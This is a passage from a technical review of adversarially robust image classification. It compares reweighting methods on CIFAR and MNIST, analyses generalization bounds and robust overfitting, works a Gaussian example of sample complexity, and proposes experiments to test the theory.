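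Networks often lose accuracy on unaltered images as they become more robust. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had the same accuracy on these images with and without reweighting, 80.8%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.1% with reweighting, and MART's fell from 68.1% to 65.5%.

The baselines are less certain. Birrell and Ebrahimi copied most of them from Bui and colleagues, but they reran soft-ball PGD training on CIFAR-10 and obtained 48.4%, compared with the published 44.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images also differed (81.7% compared with 86.4%), so the two runs probably differed in more than their random seeds. Still, the 3.6-point difference between two versions of the same method is larger than the headline gain of 1.9 points. Neither study reports the spread over repeated training runs for these comparisons, so it is hard to say how much of any single gain would remain if training were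 repeated.

On MNIST, Birrell and Ebrahimi compared several divergences under a PGD attack of 0.1. Ordinary PGD training reached 97.1% accuracy. Reweighting with KL reached 97.7%, and adding the unaltered images to the KL loss raised this to 98.1%. An α-divergence reached 97.3% without the unaltered images and 98.1% with them, so most of its gain over ordinary PGD training appeared only after they were added. For CIFAR, Birrell and Ebrahimi do not state which of the two divergences produced each result. The choice of divergence matters for the theory because the constant w_max, which multiplies the error bound, can be far larger for KL.

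None of the CIFAR results with reweighting fully satisfies the assumptions of the reweighting theorem. The TRADES and MART versions violate them by using a hard ball and by treating the unaltered image as part of the label. PGD training with a soft ball comes closest. If the unaltered images enter as a separate average without reweighting, the proof needs only an extra term for ordinary sampling error, though the cross-entropy loss would still have to be bounded. Reweighting added only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 in this setting.

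### Robust overfitting under a fixed bound

The gap between training and test performance is closer to what the theorems describe. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, where robust test error rose by 8.2 points late in training. If robust training error fell at the same time, the generalization gap grew by more than 8.2 points.

Birrell and Shen's bound decreases even as the network gets worse on the population, because its complexity term stays the same while the optimization error ε_opt falls. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows for the largest gap of any model in the class, but it means the bound cannot be used to decide when to stop training.

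Overfitting also complicates the comparison of transport costs. Bui and colleagues trained ResNet18 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), last cut the learning rate at epoch 100, and do not mention early stopping. Part of the soft ball's advantage could therefore come from less overfitting in the second half of training. Comparing each method's best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images, would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

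One way to reduce overfitting is to give the adversary some control over sampling error as well. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a Wasserstein distance for the attack and a KL divergence for the statistical error. They report that this significantly reduced robust overfitting. They also prove that, with high probability, the robust training loss is an upper bound on the loss under attack on new data. This guarantee does not bound the excess risk.

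### Why robust learning can need more samples

Birrell and Shen conclude that moving from ordinary to robust training does not significantly weaken the error bounds. Schmidt and colleagues proved a √d growth in sample size for robust learning, where d is the number of input coordinates. Both results are true despite seeming to conflict, and a version of Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model shows how they are compatible.

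Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the input be

$$x=y\mu+\sigma z,$$

where each coordinate of the unknown vector μ is +1 or −1 and z is standard Gaussian noise. A simple learner averages yx over the n training samples to get a weight vector w, and then predicts the sign of w·x. Each coordinate of w has an error of typical size σ/√n.

These errors mostly cancel when the classifier sees an ordinary input, because w·x adds them up with random signs. An attacker who may change each coordinate by δ can choose the sign of every change to match w. This lowers the margin by δ times the sum of the absolute weights, in which the errors do not cancel. The probability of a mistake on a new input under attack is approximately

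$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1-\delta\,E|1+\tau g|}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right),\qquad \tau=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function and g is a standard Gaussian variable. Setting δ = 0 gives the ordinary error.

With d = 10,000 and σ = 6.5, training on a single sample gives an ordinary test error of 1%. The table shows how the errors fall with n when δ = 0.25. The classifier makes no mistakes on its training data, with or without the attack, so its test errors equal its generalization gaps.

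| Training samples | Ordinary test error | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 42% |
| 4 | Below 0.001% | 7% |
| 6 | Below 0.001% | 1% |

Six samples are still very few, but the number grows with the dimension. If σ is adjusted at each dimension so that one sample gives an ordinary error of 1%, reaching 1% error under attack takes about 28 samples for a million coordinates and about 210 for 100 million. A better learner could not avoid this growth, because Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every method, although it assumes that μ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

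The gap also grows with δ. With four samples and d = 10,000, the error under attack is 0.2% for δ = 0.125, 7% for δ = 0.25 and 53% for δ = 0.375. A classifier that knew μ would have almost no error in any of these cases, so nearly all of the error is excess risk from having too few samples.

Applying Birrell and Shen's theorem here requires cutting off the Gaussian tails and replacing the error rate with a loss of finite slope. Even with a parameter slope of only 1, 4D_n is about 3,200 at n = 4, whether δ is 0 or 0.375. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 4 billion samples. Ordinary learning actually requires one sample and robust learning requires six, so the bound can stay the same while the actual difficulty changes a great deal.

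The bound allows for the largest possible gap of any classifier with 10,000 weights. The covering number is no larger under a hard-ball attack, but it does not measure how much damage the attacker can do to the particular classifier that a learner picks from a small sample.

A sharper bound may not show the difference either. For linear classifiers, Awasthi and colleagues' bound on the Rademacher complexity includes a term for the attack, which here adds δ√d/(2√n) if the weight vector has length at most 1. The inputs have length about 658, so the bound without the attack term is about 658/√n. Even at δ = 0.375, the attack adds only 18.75/√n, or about 3%, although the error at n = 4 rises from practically zero to 53%. A small increase in an upper bound is therefore weak evidence that robust training needs few additional samples.

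### Why higher accuracy does not support a bound

Accuracy measures only the trained model, while excess robust risk also depends on the best model in the class. For example, a model with a robust loss of 0.50 has an excess risk of 0.10 if the best model in its class achieves 0.40. A model with a loss of 0.45 has an excess risk of 0.20 if the best in its class achieves 0.25. If both losses are measured against the same attacker, the second model is better even though its excess risk is twice as high.

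The attacks used in testing also usually differ from those assumed in training. Bui and colleagues train against a soft ball, and Birrell and Ebrahimi train against an adversary who also reweights samples, but both test with attacks that stay within a fixed limit and weight every image equally. A training method can improve performance against such attacks even if it is far from optimal against the adversary it trains against.

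Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, compared with 10% of CIFAR-10, so w_max is far larger for CIFAR-100 and the theorem's guarantee is much weaker. Yet reweighting improved accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 for all three losses. This does not refute the theorem, but it means the accuracy gains cannot be used to confirm how the bound depends on class frequency.

### An experiment that would test the predictions

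A direct test of the bounds needs a population whose robust loss can be computed. One could use two-dimensional inputs in a square, a few classes, and a classifier with about ten parameters and a loss between 0 and 1. Searching a fine grid would find the worst move for each input with almost no attack error. Ten million samples could approximate the population, since their average loss is accurate to about 0.0002.

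To test the dependence on n, one would train on 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 samples, with perhaps 200 independent draws of each size. An error of order 1/√n halves at every step. The excess risk should be recorded separately from the difference between the optimal values because the excess risk may fall faster. That would be consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound. With constants this large, the experiment is very unlikely to violate the bound, so it is more informative to compare how the measured errors and the bound change with n.

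The dependence on r would distinguish between the theories. For a 2-Wasserstein ball without reweighting, lowering the budget from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the radius by a factor of ten. The radius term in Lee and Raginsky's bound then grows tenfold, Birrell and Shen's bound stays constant, and the main neighbourhood term in An and Gao's bound shrinks by a factor of ten. One would have to check that λ stays above zero, since otherwise the adversary is not using its whole budget and changing r may have no effect.

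**Class frequency** matters only with reweighting. One test is to hold n at 32,000 and reduce the share of the rarest class from 10% to 1% without changing the inputs within each class, which makes the constant w_max grow at least tenfold. A second test should use losses that reach the same maximum in every class. According to the proof, rare classes should then no longer matter, so if the error still grew in the same way, that would suggest a different cause.

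The same setup could test whether the error for KL actually grows exponentially with M, as the bound does. Raising M from 1 to 10 multiplies w_max by about 8,100 for KL, but less than doubles it for α = 2 when the rarest class makes up about 10% of the data. If the measured errors for the two divergences grow by similar factors, the exponential dependence in the KL bound comes mainly from the method of proof.

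One could train neural networks on nested subsets of 5,000 to 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with several random seeds and the same number of gradient updates for each subset. The first experiments should leave out generated images, because adding them changes the population as well as n. With the loss clipped at 1, the average over the 10,000 test images would estimate each network's robust loss under the chosen attack with a one-sided error of at most 0.012, at 95% confidence. This is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.1 shrinking by half. The experiments would measure the generalization gap and not the excess risk, which would require the exact worst attack and the best network in the class.
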